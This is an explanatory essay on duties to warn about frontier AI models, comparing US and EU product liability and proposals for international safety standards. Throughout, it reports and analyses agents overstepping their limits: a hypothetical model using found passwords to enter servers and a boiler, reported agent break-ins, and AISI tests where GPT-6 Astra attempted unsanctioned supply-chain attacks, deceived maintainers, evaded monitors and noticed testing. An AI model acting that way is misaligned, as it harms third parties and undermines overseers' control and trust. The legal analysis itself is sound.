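# Duties to warn about frontier AI and proposals for international safety standards

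## What developers know about their models and who else needs to know

A duty to warn is a legal obligation to tell someone about a danger that they could not easily discover alone. Makers of medicines and power tools owe this duty to the people who use them, and in much of the United States a psychotherapist whose patient threatens to hurt somebody may owe it to the intended victim. Courts have barely begun to test how far such duties bind the companies that train the most capable AI models. There is also debate over whether countries should agree on common safety standards for those models, which could specify in advance what a company has to test, record and disclose.

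### From developer to user

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write text, produce computer code and operate software, whereas older AI programs did a single job. The developer is the company that trains the model and decides whether to release it. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, the developer collects and cleans data, runs a first round of training that takes weeks or months of computing, and then refines the model with examples and feedback, testing it along the way. A leading system now costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch, which keeps the number of developers small.

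A model becomes a product when someone adds components such as a chat window, filters and web access. Engineers call the combination a system. GPT-5 is a model, for example, and ChatGPT is a system built around several models. Sometimes the developer builds the system itself and sells it to the public. Often this is done by a deployer, a business or public body that builds a model into its own product or service. An airline's customer-service chatbot, for instance, may send each question over the internet to the developer's computers and show the traveller the reply. The traveller is the user, and may not know whose model produced the answer.

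Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the numbers set during training, so that anyone can download and run the model. The developer cannot monitor copies running on other people's computers as it can a model running on its own.

### What the developer can see

Most knowledge of a new model's dangers starts with its developer, which runs the first tests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the release of its model GPT-6 Astra, describes a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. OpenAI reported that Astra drew about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reported that Astra had more control over the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read, and could sometimes evade those monitors under adversarial conditions. Outside researchers could not have repeated the simulation because they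 did not have the tasks.

Once a model is on sale, its developer also has logs of its use. OpenAI runs automated monitoring for misbehaviour whenever Astra operates tools for outside users. Developers also watch for misuse by customers and can close an account when they find it. A developer may therefore learn that its model is dangerous and, separately, that a particular user is dangerous.

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, discuss models that developers use for their own research, some of them more capable than any on sale. They want developers to disclose two figures that outsiders could not estimate: how long such a model works without human steering (seconds, minutes, hours or days) and what share of the changes to the training software a human expert reviews.

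Developers have good reasons to keep some of this to themselves. Describing a safeguard helps people who want to get around it, and training details are valuable to competitors. Silence can also hide embarrassing practices, and Charnock and colleagues concede that no form of disclosure fully removes a company's concern about its reputation. They also offer a good reason to give outsiders access. David Rein of METR, which tests AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities.

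Even an official who can demand documents depends on what the company provides. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the conduct of its experimental AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own). He alleges that the company answered his subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report and had engaged constructively with his office, and no court has tested the allegation.

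Developers do not know everything about their models, though. According to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, Anthropic admits in the draft prospectus for its share sale that models may notice when the company is testing them, which limits what the tests can show, and that some abilities may go unnoticed until after release. Deployers can also introduce dangers of their own. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of models that researchers had retrained to sound warm. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models. A deployer that only wanted a friendlier chatbot could therefore create a fault that the developer never had a chance to see.

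Knowing that models are unreliable is also different from knowing how a particular model will fail, and a useful warning requires the second kind of knowledge. Nonprofit groups that sued five developers on 12 November 2026 allege the first kind. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reproduces their claim that the companies know their systems do not consistently act as intended.

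### One test result and the people it concerns

Suppose a developer tests what its new model does when it gets stuck by giving it 1,000 office tasks and withholding a permission that each one requires. In 980 runs, the model stops and reports the problem. In the other 20, without being asked, it finds a password in an old file and logs in to another company's server that holds the missing information. A software firm wants to build this model into a bookkeeping product that a shop's bookkeeper will use, and the server belongs to one of the shop's suppliers.

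After its own agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model stays within its limits when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, while Astra did so 0% of the time. Both figures are OpenAI's own, from *GPT-6 Astra*.

The bookkeeper needs to know only a few things before she connects the product to real accounts. The model sometimes uses access that nobody gave it, and a percentage for how often this happens would not help her much. She should keep passwords out of its reach and know where to look for signs of trouble and how to stop the model.

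The software firm can't apply the 2% rate directly to its customers' tasks, because every task in the test had a missing permission. Suppose its customers run 5,000 tasks a day and one in fifty has that problem. The model would then get stuck 100 times a day and break in about twice, whereas applying the 2% rate to all the tasks would give 100 intrusions. Two a day is still intolerable, but it calls for a different remedy. To choose one, the firm needs to know what the test tasks were, which safeguards were on, and which settings lowered the rate. It needs this information before it commits to the model and again at every update, since the model's behaviour can change while the firm's own software stays the same.

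The supplier is the hardest party to warn. Before an intrusion, nobody can say which servers the model will enter, and a notice to every server owner would be almost useless. Afterwards, the supplier needs to know within hours which machine the model entered and when, what it copied or altered, and which password to cancel. The supplier is not a customer of anyone involved and may not notice the intrusion on its own. *AI safety cannot be left to Silicon Valley*, an Indian Express editorial on OpenAI agents that got into American and Australian government systems, stresses that the governments had not detected the breaches themselves.

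A government has reason to want the finding earlier than anyone else. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how states could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, describes the extreme case, in which a company trains and releases a catastrophically dangerous model before officials know it exists. Twenty break-ins in a test are far less serious, but an official who receives reports from several developers can see whether they are all finding the same fault, which no single company can do. The official would want the test method and the plan for a fix before the developer releases the model or uses it internally, and then prompt notice of any real intrusion. A score alone would not be enough because, as *The Closing Window* concedes, benchmark results are hard to translate into a level of risk.

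A rival developer also needs to know, because it may be about to release a model with the same behaviour. If it knew the design of the test and any suspected cause in the training, it could check its own model in time. The developer that found the behaviour has less commercial reason to tell rivals than to tell anyone else, and voluntary commitments to do so are weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one company half marks for sharing information with governments and the industry. Under its framework, the company will only "aim to" inform the authorities about a serious unmitigated risk, and it "may" consider telling other organisations.

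Exact instructions for provoking a break-in would also help someone who wanted to cause one, so not everyone should get every detail. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) favoured tiers, with general findings for a wide audience and detailed scenarios and numbers for trusted technical bodies. Charnock and colleagues propose a similar system, with summaries for the public and sensitive details for regulators and trusted outsiders. Tiers seem right, but they leave open when each audience should get the information, and timing can determine whether a warning is useful. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* described some remaining risks before release and promised further details of the company's tests at launch in the system card, the developer's published report on a model's tested capabilities, risks and safeguards. A deployer with only the public documents would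 have had to wait until launch day for the details it needed to plan a safe product.

Investors already receive a version of the warning in this example. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the risks in the company's share filing include models acting against a user's intent by gaining access to third-party systems. A general statement like that may be enough for someone deciding whether to buy shares, but the software firm could do very little with it.

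### Three duties called "failure to warn"

Failure to warn is a legal claim that a party caused harm by not giving a warning it owed. In arguments about AI, people use the phrase for duties that differ in whom they protect and where the knowledge of the risk comes from.

If the bookkeeper or the software firm suffers a loss, either could bring a product liability claim because the developer knew from its tests how the model behaved and did not tell its users. They would still have to prove that the developer owed them a warning and that a warning would have made a difference. Users and their families have brought similar claims against chatbot companies. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal court in Florida let claims of defective design and failure to warn proceed in May 2025, and the case settled before any ruling on the merits, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos.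 Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*.

In a second version of the case, the model works perfectly, but the bookkeeper's messages to it show that she is planning to attack the supplier's owner. The danger now comes from a person. The developer learns of it by monitoring conversations, and a warning would mean passing private messages to the police or the owner. A duty to warn third parties is an obligation to alert the police or a likely victim that another person may cause harm. Whether developers have this duty is undecided, and it is at issue in suits that families filed in April 2026 after a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI has confirmed it banned the shooter's account eight months before the attack and did not alert the authorities. The same suits also allege that ChatGPT was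 a defective product, according to NPR's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026), so a single complaint can raise both product defects and the duty to warn third parties, which readers have to distinguish.

Incident reporting means notifying an authority of a harmful or dangerous event within a fixed time. The duty normally comes from a statute or regulation and can apply even when nobody has been hurt. The usual sanction is a penalty paid to the state, whereas a successful plaintiff in the other two situations would collect damages. Some reports are due on a regular schedule rather than after an event. Charnock and colleagues note that California's SB 53, a 2025 statute, requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

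A developer could meet one of these duties and breach another. It could also print a clear warning in the manual and file its report on time without telling the supplier about the break-in. None of the duties would require it to tell the supplier, because the supplier is not a user, no dangerous person is involved, and the report went to somebody else.

### The vocabulary of standards

A technical standard is an agreed written specification for how to build, test or manage something. It is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists one, ISO/IEC 42001:2023, which covers how a company manages its AI work. A standard for the bookkeeping case would be much narrower. It might specify how many blocked tasks to run, which safeguards to have on, and how to write up the result.

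A regulation is a binding rule that a public authority makes and can enforce. In EU law, the word also means a type of statute that applies directly in every member state. A treaty is a binding agreement between states, and it generally applies to companies through the laws each state passes to implement it.

Conformity assessment is the testing, audit or certification that shows whether a product or company has met a standard. Under mutual recognition, jurisdictions agree to accept each other's tests or certificates, which saves developers from repeating them but requires each side to trust the other's testers. A safe harbour reduces or removes liability for those who meet stated conditions. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* reports that workshop participants wanted a safe harbour for disclosure, because a company that expects to be sued over information it discloses has a strong reason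 to suppress it.

Duties to warn and international standards are discussed together because the chain from developer to user crosses borders. If the developer of the bookkeeping model is in California, the software firm in Ireland, the shop in Kenya and the supplier in Singapore, one break-in concerns four legal systems, which may differ on what counts as an incident, who must report it and how fast. Bengio and colleagues also point out that a small number of models underpin services in many sectors, so a fault in one can spread to everything built on it. By their figures, 64.5% of the notable models of 2024 came from the United States and 24.2% from China. Most other countries therefore rely largely on models trained and tested elsewhere. If each country sets its own rules, companies may move to wherever the rules are weakest, or face national standards that contradict one another.

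Common rules also have drawbacks. Bengio and colleagues list lost sovereignty, less room to experiment with different rules, and slow negotiations among states that want different things. The case for common rules looks strongest for the test itself, since a model that takes passwords in California will probably take them in Kenya. It is weaker for reporting a user to the police, which depends on local privacy law and on what the police there can do with the information.

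## When a missing warning makes a product defective in law

A product that works exactly as its maker intended can still be defective in law if nobody warned the buyer about a danger. In *Jackson v. Coast Paint and Lacquer Company* (1974), a federal appeals court explained that even a perfectly manufactured product may be unreasonably dangerous without a warning.

The bookkeeping model would fit this area of law poorly, because its break-ins would mostly cost businesses money. Product liability mainly compensates people for injuries and damaged property, and the European rules exclude property used only for business. Suppose another deployer builds the same model into a household assistant that manages a family's files and heating. One night in January, the family asks it to cut the fuel bill. The thermostat rejects any setting below 12°C, so the model finds the installer's password in an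 old email, logs in and turns the boiler off. A pipe bursts and ruins the floor, and a grandmother goes to hospital with hypothermia. The developer had seen its model use stray passwords in 20 of 1,000 blocked office tasks, but warned neither the deployer nor the family.

### The elements of the American claim

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law, so the rules vary. Courts often start from the Restatements, which are summaries of the law written and revised by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. A Restatement becomes binding only when a court or legislature adopts it. Section 402A of the Second Restatement, from 1965, makes the seller of a product "in a defective condition unreasonably dangerous to the user" liable for physical harm, even if the seller took all possible care. The vast majority of states have adopted it, according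 to CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a chapter of an open law textbook.

Under comment j, an official note on that section, a seller may have to give a warning to keep its product from being unreasonably dangerous. The comment's main example is an ingredient that many people are allergic to and would not expect to find. A seller that knows of the danger, or would have discovered it with reasonable skill and foresight, must warn about it.

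The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, published in 1998, divides product defects into manufacturing errors, unsafe designs, and inadequate instructions or warnings. Under section 2(c), a product has a warning defect if reasonable instructions or warnings could have reduced or avoided its foreseeable risks, and leaving them out makes the product "not reasonably safe". The institute says the Third Restatement supersedes the older section 402A, but courts choose for themselves, and many still apply section 402A.

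Under either text, a claimant has to show that the risk was foreseeable, that the seller knew or should have known of it, that the warning was inadequate, and that the inadequate warning caused an injury.

The family's lawyer would probably start with foreseeability. The developer's tests involved office software, not boilers, so a lot depends on how broadly a judge describes the risk. The same test result could be described as using passwords nobody gave the model, which it could plainly also do with a heating system, or as entering company servers, which sounds like a different danger. The family's own conduct matters too. Section 402A originally imposed no liability for injuries from mishandling or excessive use, according to In Compliance Magazine. Asking an assistant to save fuel is neither, but someone who had spent the evening tricking the model into breaking its rules would have a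 weaker claim.

In this example, the developer's own test results make its knowledge easy to prove. If it had never run the test, the dispute would be over what it should have known, and courts generally hold manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field. Since OpenAI already tests for this behaviour, a competitor would struggle to argue that no expert would have thought to do so.

The developer gave no warning, but the deployer's app might have displayed a line such as "AI can make mistakes". That line would be hard to defend under New Mexico's standard jury instruction, *Warning or directions; adequacy* (NMOneSource), which requires a warning to catch the attention of a foreseeable user, be understandable, and disclose the nature and extent of the danger. The disclosure must include any harmful consequence that the user would not work out from a general warning.

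Section 2(c) gives courts less guidance, since it does not define a reasonable warning. A review in Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, supports a proposal by James Henderson and Aaron Twerski, the law professors who drafted the Third Restatement, for a "reasonable alternative warning" requirement. Claimants would have to propose the wording they think the seller should have used. This would be useful in AI cases because a jury can evaluate a sentence like "The assistant may log in to your devices with passwords it finds in your email" and consider what the family would have done after reading it.

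That last question, causation, is often the hardest part of a warning claim, because the family has to show that a proper warning, which was never given, would have prevented the harm. Comment j lets a seller who gives a warning assume that people will read and heed it. Many courts have applied this assumption in the claimant's favour, presuming that the user would have followed an adequate warning if the seller had given one. Lawyers call this the heeding presumption. The law professor Mark Geistfeld reported in *Inadequate Product Warnings and Causation*, written while the Third Restatement was still a draft, that most courts presumed causation. He criticised the draft for making claimants prove it, because sellers would then have too little incentive to warn about risks they could not remove.

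People often ignore warnings, so the defendant can rebut the presumption with evidence that the claimant would have ignored this one. Such evidence is unusually easy to find with software, because the deployer's logs may show that the family dismissed every notice within a second. The family could reply that a warning to the deployer would have been enough, because a software firm that knew about the password habit could have kept the assistant out of the family's email. I expect this to be the stronger argument in many cases, because a firm, unlike a family, has engineers to act on a warning.

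The hospital bill and the ruined floor both count as injury. A purely financial loss usually does not, because American courts generally leave it to contract law. A bookkeeper whose only loss was a client would have to seek compensation under her contract with the software firm.

### Negligence and strict liability

The family could sue in negligence, which concerns the seller's conduct, or in strict liability, which concerns the product. Under the negligence test in section 388 of the Second Restatement, quoted in *Anderson v. Klix Chemical Co*, a supplier is liable if it knows or has reason to know that its product is likely to be dangerous in its expected use, has no reason to believe that users will realise the danger, and fails to take reasonable care to tell them.

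Strict liability and negligence are nearly the same for warnings, because strict liability under comment j also depends on what the seller knew or should have known. They differ sharply for manufacturing errors, where strict liability makes even the most careful factory pay when a defective bottle explodes. California still distinguishes the two theories for warnings. In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas* (1991), its Supreme Court held that a seller is strictly liable for failing to warn of a risk that was known or knowable from the best scientific knowledge available, even if a reasonable company might have decided against a warning.

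Suppose the developer's safety team discussed the 20 break-ins and concluded in good faith that another notice would distract people from more serious ones. A jury could find that decision reasonable and reject the negligence claim. Under the California rule, the developer could still be liable even if the decision was reasonable. But strict liability applies only to products, and American courts have not settled whether a chatbot is a product.

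### Obvious dangers, later discoveries and safer designs

A seller does not have to warn people about dangers they already know. The law firm Hanson Bridgett traces this rule to the period before strict liability, and it survives in section 388's condition that users will not realise the danger for themselves. A developer might argue that by 2026 everyone knew AI models were unreliable. But knowing that an assistant may give a wrong answer is very different from knowing that it may search old emails for a password and use it on the boiler, so the argument would work better against a user who trusted a chatbot's arithmetic without checking it.

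The exception is justified because warnings cost almost nothing to add, so leaving one out can nearly always look careless in hindsight, yet too many desensitise or confuse users, as Open Casebook's *Products Liability* points out. A developer that listed every odd behaviour from its tests would make the warning about passwords hard to find.

Section 10 of the Third Restatement extends the duty to warn past the sale. A seller must issue a later warning if a reasonable seller would. This duty applies when the seller knows or should know of a substantial risk, the people to warn can be identified and are probably unaware of it, a warning can practically reach them and they can act on it, and the danger is serious enough to justify the effort. States differ on whether they accept this duty and how far it goes.

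A developer that runs its model on its own computers would satisfy these conditions more easily than most manufacturers. It has a list of its deployers and can email them all the same day. Each deployer has a list of families, which the developer lacks. A developer that publishes its model's weights may not know who holds a copy, and a notice on the download page might be all it could reasonably provide.

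Under the Third Restatement, an adequate warning does not excuse a defective design. Some courts had concluded otherwise from comment j, which states that a product is not defective if it carries a warning and is safe when users follow the warning. The Texas Supreme Court also rejected that reading in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998). A mechanic mounted a 16-inch tyre on a 16.5-inch rim, despite an express warning against it on the tyre's label, and the tyre exploded. The court upheld the verdict against the manufacturer because there was evidence that a safer design would have prevented the explosion.

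A safer design for the household assistant might be a software rule that blocks it from using any password the family has not approved for the task. If the rule was cheap to add and left the assistant useful, even a perfect warning would not excuse leaving it out. Claimants usually have to identify a reasonable alternative design, a requirement that CALI describes as controversial. OpenAI's published figures would help them a little, because the improvement from its older model to Astra suggests that developers can reduce the behaviour. The claimants would still have to show that the remedy was available when the older model went on sale.

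### Warning the family through the deployer

The developer in this example has no direct contact with the family. It sells access to its model through an interface, and the deployer decides what appears on the screen. The law has long dealt with suppliers in this position. A drug company, for instance, normally warns the doctor, who then advises the patient.

Outside medicine, the test is whether relying on the intermediary was reasonable. The American Law Institute reports that the Supreme Court of Utah adopted this approach because a supplier may find it nearly impossible to warn the final user directly. The factors include how serious the risk is and how likely the intermediary is to pass the information on. California's Supreme Court set a more definite rule in *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), a case about a supplier of raw asbestos. The supplier must either warn the buyer adequately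 or sell to a sophisticated buyer that it knows is aware, or should be aware, of the specific danger. It must also actually and reasonably rely on the buyer to warn users further down the chain.

On these tests, the defence fails because the developer gave the deployer nothing to pass on, and the deployer could not have learned of the password habit from general knowledge about AI. The result would be less certain if the developer had mentioned the 20 break-ins deep in a long system card. The developer might reasonably expect a large software company with its own safety team to find the passage, but relying on a start-up with two employees to do so looks much less reasonable. Contract terms requiring deployers to display a notice would help the developer, at least until it learned that a deployer was ignoring them.

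### DeVries and products that need an added part

Responsibility is harder to divide when the danger comes from a combination of products. The US Supreme Court's *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019) concerned pumps, blowers and turbines sold to the US Navy. The equipment needed asbestos insulation or parts to work as intended, but the Navy often added the asbestos itself after delivery. Two veterans, Kenneth McAfee and John DeVries, developed cancer. The asbestos makers had gone bankrupt and the Navy was apparently immune from suit, so the families sued the equipment makers for failing to warn.

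Lower courts had disagreed about such cases. Some held a manufacturer responsible whenever it could foresee that people would use its product with a dangerous part. Others accepted the "bare-metal defence", under which a manufacturer is responsible only for parts that it made, sold or installed itself. The Supreme Court rejected both approaches by six votes to three. It reasoned that a foreseeability test would require companies to imagine every possible combination and would give users too many warnings. It considered the bare-metal defence too lenient on manufacturers, because the maker of the main product often understands the finished combination better than the maker of a part.

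The majority held that a manufacturer must warn when its product requires the part, it knows or has reason to know that the combination is likely to be dangerous in its intended use, and it has no reason to believe that users will realise this. A product "requires" a part if, for example, the manufacturer tells buyers to add it or the product would be useless without it. The Court sent the case back for the trial court to apply the test, without deciding whether the companies were liable. It also limited the rule to maritime law, where courts have traditionally shown special concern for sailors.

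The household assistant is like the pump in DeVries, with the model in place of the asbestos. The assistant is useless without a model, so on the court's reasoning the deployer would have to warn about dangers it knew or had reason to know of, even if each family connected a model through its own account. The deployer's duty would not relieve the developer of its own, since even the dissenting judges agreed that the asbestos suppliers had to warn about the asbestos.

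Comparing a model to the bare metal helps its developer only if the danger comes from something added later. A developer might make the comparison because a model built to operate other software does nothing useful until somebody connects it to that software. But the password habit was in the model from the start, so the ordinary duty to warn about one's own product covers it. A better example of an addition is a deployer's decision to retrain the model to sound warmer, which makes it somewhat less accurate. The model does not require such retraining, so under DeVries the developer would not owe a warning about it merely because it was foreseeable.

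Outside maritime law, a supplier generally has to warn only about the risks of its own product, not those of the larger system that contains it. Faegre Drinker's *A Component Part Supplier's Duty to Warn* contrasts this rule, from section 5 of the Third Restatement, with the broader duty in DeVries. A component maker can still be liable if the component itself is defective, or if the maker takes a substantial part in building it into a product and that integration makes the product defective. A developer whose engineers designed the connection to the boiler would have difficulty arguing that it only supplied a component.

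Justice Neil Gorsuch, in dissent, wanted to keep the traditional rule everywhere. He argued that making several companies warn about one danger weakens the incentive of the company that knows it best. He also asked whether a manufacturer may assume that the other company will give its own warning, and the majority did not answer. The question matters for AI because the developer has run the tests, while the deployer knows what its customers will connect. Each has part of the information and can claim to have relied on the other. If the developer keeps its results secret, the deployer can also argue that it had no reason to know of the danger, which may leave the family with a good claim against only one of them.

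### The European directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes a manufacturer liable, even without fault, if its product was defective and caused damage. A missing warning is one of the facts that can make a product defective, but the directive creates no separate claim for failure to warn.

The directive applies to products that companies first market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original cutoff was 9 December, but the previous directive, from 1985, covered only products marketed before 9 December, so neither applied to a product that went on sale that day. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date in May 2026. GPT-6 Astra was released in September 2026, so the old rules apply to it at first. A later update that substantially modifies it could bring it under the new rules, because the directive's preamble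 treats a substantially modified product as new.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. A claimant sues under the national statute, and if the country has not passed one, she generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company. She would therefore need to check whether the country has passed its law and what exceptions it contains.

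The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), in the version from shortly before signature, treats software as a product. According to its recitals, which help courts interpret the articles, this applies whether the software sits on a device or reaches the user through the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. Information is not a product, however, so the rules do not cover the contents of an e-book. Turning off a boiler is clearly an action by software rather than information, but a chatbot's written advice to take the wrong dose of a medicine is harder to classify, and courts have not yet had the chance to decide.

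The directive does not cover free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside any commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a product it sells is liable for the software's defects, so a deployer could be the only party liable for a flaw in a free model.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that the public at large has a right to expect. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the product's instructions and labelling, its reasonably foreseeable use, the effect of other products likely to be connected to it, the needs of its intended users, any recall, and any ability to keep learning after release. The household assistant could foreseeably be connected to a boiler and used by an elderly resident.

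Warnings count for less here than in the United States. Under recital 31, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a manufacturer cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. If the public is entitled to expect that a heating assistant will never use an installer's password, a notice that it might would not help the developer. The family's claim would then rest on the assistant's use of the password, with the missing warning as supporting evidence.

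Liability also continues after release. According to recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The product remains within the manufacturer's control as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. While it has that control, the manufacturer cannot defend itself by showing that the defect appeared after the sale if the cause was its software, an update, or the lack of an update necessary for safety. Hosted models stay within the developer's control for as long as they run. The directive does not oblige anyone to issue updates, but a developer that discovers a dangerous fault and leaves it in place may have to pay for the damage.

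The family could sue the deployer as the manufacturer of the assistant, the developer as the manufacturer of a defective component, or both, and either might have to pay the full amount. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative is also liable. No contract can limit what the family recovers. Telling the deployer about the danger does not in itself give the developer a defence, so the American rules on intermediaries have no direct counterpart in EU law. The developer could still argue that the fault lay in the assistant's design, for example because the deployer gave the model access to the family's email.

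### Proof and undiscoverable defects in Europe

The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the developer will hold most of the evidence. Once the family has shown that its claim is plausible, the court must order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. This can include documents that the developer has to compile specially, and the court can protect trade secrets. An obvious request would be the test report with the 20 break-ins. If the developer does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.

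A court must also presume a defect if an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage. Texas law is much stricter for claimants. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Ledesma* (2007), which CALI reproduces, a jury awarded $215,380 to a driver who blamed a defective axle for his crash. The Texas Supreme Court ordered a new trial and stressed that a malfunction alone does not generally prove a defect.

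Another presumption applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, even after disclosure. The claimant then only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. Recital 48 gives machine learning as an example, and a claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works to show the difficulty. If a defect is already established and the damage is typical of it, the court presumes the causal link. The defendant can rebut all of these presumptions.

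The weak point is the start of the case, when a family that woke up to a cold house may not know that the assistant used a password, or even that it had anything to do with the boiler. The family must show that its claim is plausible before it can demand the log, and it may struggle to do that without the log.

A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, regardless of what the company itself knew. The developer of the household model cannot use this defence, because it had discovered the defect. A developer would have a better case if the behaviour appeared only when the model detected that it was not being tested. But recital 52 refers to knowledge during the whole period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control, so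 if researchers published a way to detect the behaviour in March, a developer still running the same model in June could probably no longer rely on the defence. Member states may keep existing laws that exclude the defence, or exclude it for specific kinds of product in the public interest.

The directive compensates only natural persons, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of data that they do not use professionally. It excludes purely financial loss, privacy violations and discrimination. The AI Liability Directive, also proposed in 2022, would have made it easier to prove fault in claims under national law, which can cover some of those harms. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. If a shop's supplier suffers a break-in, both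 businesses therefore still depend on contract and on each country's fault rules.

The table follows the household case through both systems, assuming that the assistant reached the European market after 8 December 2026.

| Question | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| What is the claim? | Negligence or strict liability for failure to warn, under state law | Liability without fault for a defective product, under national law based on the directive |
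| Is the assistant a product? | In dispute for strict liability; negligence may still apply | Yes, including when it runs in the cloud |
| Does the missing warning matter? | It can make the product defective by itself | It is one circumstance in judging whether the product was safe enough |
| Would a clear warning have protected the developer? | Often, unless a reasonable safer design was available | Not if the product was otherwise defective |
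| Does it matter that the developer knew? | Yes, the claimant must show that it knew or should have known | Not for the basic claim, but knowledge defeats the defence of undiscoverable risk |
| Could the developer have relied on the deployer to warn? | Yes, if the reliance was reasonable; here it told the deployer nothing | Not as a defence in itself; the family can sue both |
| How does the family prove causation? | Many states presume that it would have heeded a warning | The court may presume the link if the damage is typical of the defect or proof is excessively difficult |
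| What if the fault emerges after release? | Some states require a later warning | The developer remains liable for software within its control |
| Which losses count? | The grandmother's injury and the ruined floor | The same, plus any private data the model destroyed |

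## What an adequate warning about a frontier model would say

A developer has to write a warning before anyone is harmed, with little more than test results as evidence, but courts judge it after the harm has occurred. The developer first identifies the hazard, estimates how often it occurs and under what conditions, and works out who needs to know. The developer then states the consequence and the precaution, delivers the warning where those people will see it in time, and revises it when the model or the evidence changes.

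The household assistant example shows why it helps to start with the hazard when writing a warning. If the developer starts with the assistant's password habit, it can tell the family to move the installer's old email to where the assistant can't reach it. Starting with the wording tends to produce "AI can make mistakes", which doesn't tell the family what to do.

### The Astra finding

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a worrying result about GPT-6 Astra on 28 September 2026, 25 days after OpenAI began releasing the model. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal et al., 2026) describes how researchers gave a pre-release version difficult hacking exercises on a simulated network. The instructions named the systems Astra was allowed to attack. Earlier attempts had failed, and the internet seemed to be open by accident.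 Other AI models simulated the outside world, so nothing Astra did reached a real system. The researchers also switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, the filters OpenAI uses to block hacking.

Without being asked, Astra tried to get harmful code into software unrelated to the exercise in 29.2% of runs, sometimes after deceiving its maintainers. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for the older GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Souly and colleagues count all attempts to deliver the code, including those that the simulated maintainers blocked, although press reports call these completed attacks. They treat the figures as a lower bound because some runs used up their budget at an earlier stage. They also ran GPT-5.5 on fewer scenarios.

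The researchers then looked closely at the ten scenarios that had provoked Astra most often in early testing. Astra acted against outside targets in 26 of 50 runs, and in 4 of 49 when the researchers added one sentence stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope.

Astra also asked for permission at least once in 82% of the runs in this group, whereas the two older models never asked. The test software always replied, "Please proceed to the next step using your best judgement". Astra treated this as permission in 44% of runs, and in some of those its reasoning had already noted that the reply was probably automatic.

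OpenAI's own test of whether models stay within their limits ranks the two newer models in the opposite order to AISI's test, and Astra never strayed in it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes planting forbidden but tempting targets beside very hard hacking problems. The targets were two services inside the test's own infrastructure, whereas AISI left open an apparent route to other people's software. A model can evidently respect one boundary and ignore another. A developer that had run only OpenAI's test would have told its customers that the new model was safer, which would have been wrong under AISI's conditions.

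### What the test leaves unknown about ordinary use

AISI's researchers designed their scenarios to elicit this behaviour, so 29.2% is not the chance that Astra will attack somebody while doing a company's accounts. To estimate that chance, a deployer would have to multiply the rate by two figures that AISI did not measure: the share of its tasks that create similar conditions (also needed for the bookkeeping model) and the share of attacks that the safeguards miss.

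The estimate depends heavily on the share of tasks that create the conditions for an attack and the share of attacks that the safeguards miss. If one task in 10,000 creates the conditions and the safeguards miss 5% of attacks, Astra would get about 1.5 attacks past the safeguards per million tasks. If one task in 100 creates the conditions and the safeguards miss half the attacks, the figure is 1,460 per million. Both sets of inputs are guesses, and a deployer has little basis for choosing between them.

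OpenAI's simulation of coding tasks done by its staff is closer to everyday work. Astra received 34 serious flags in the simulation, about one per 1,600 tasks. But the flags cover many kinds of overreach, and OpenAI cautions that the simulation does not directly measure safety outside the company.

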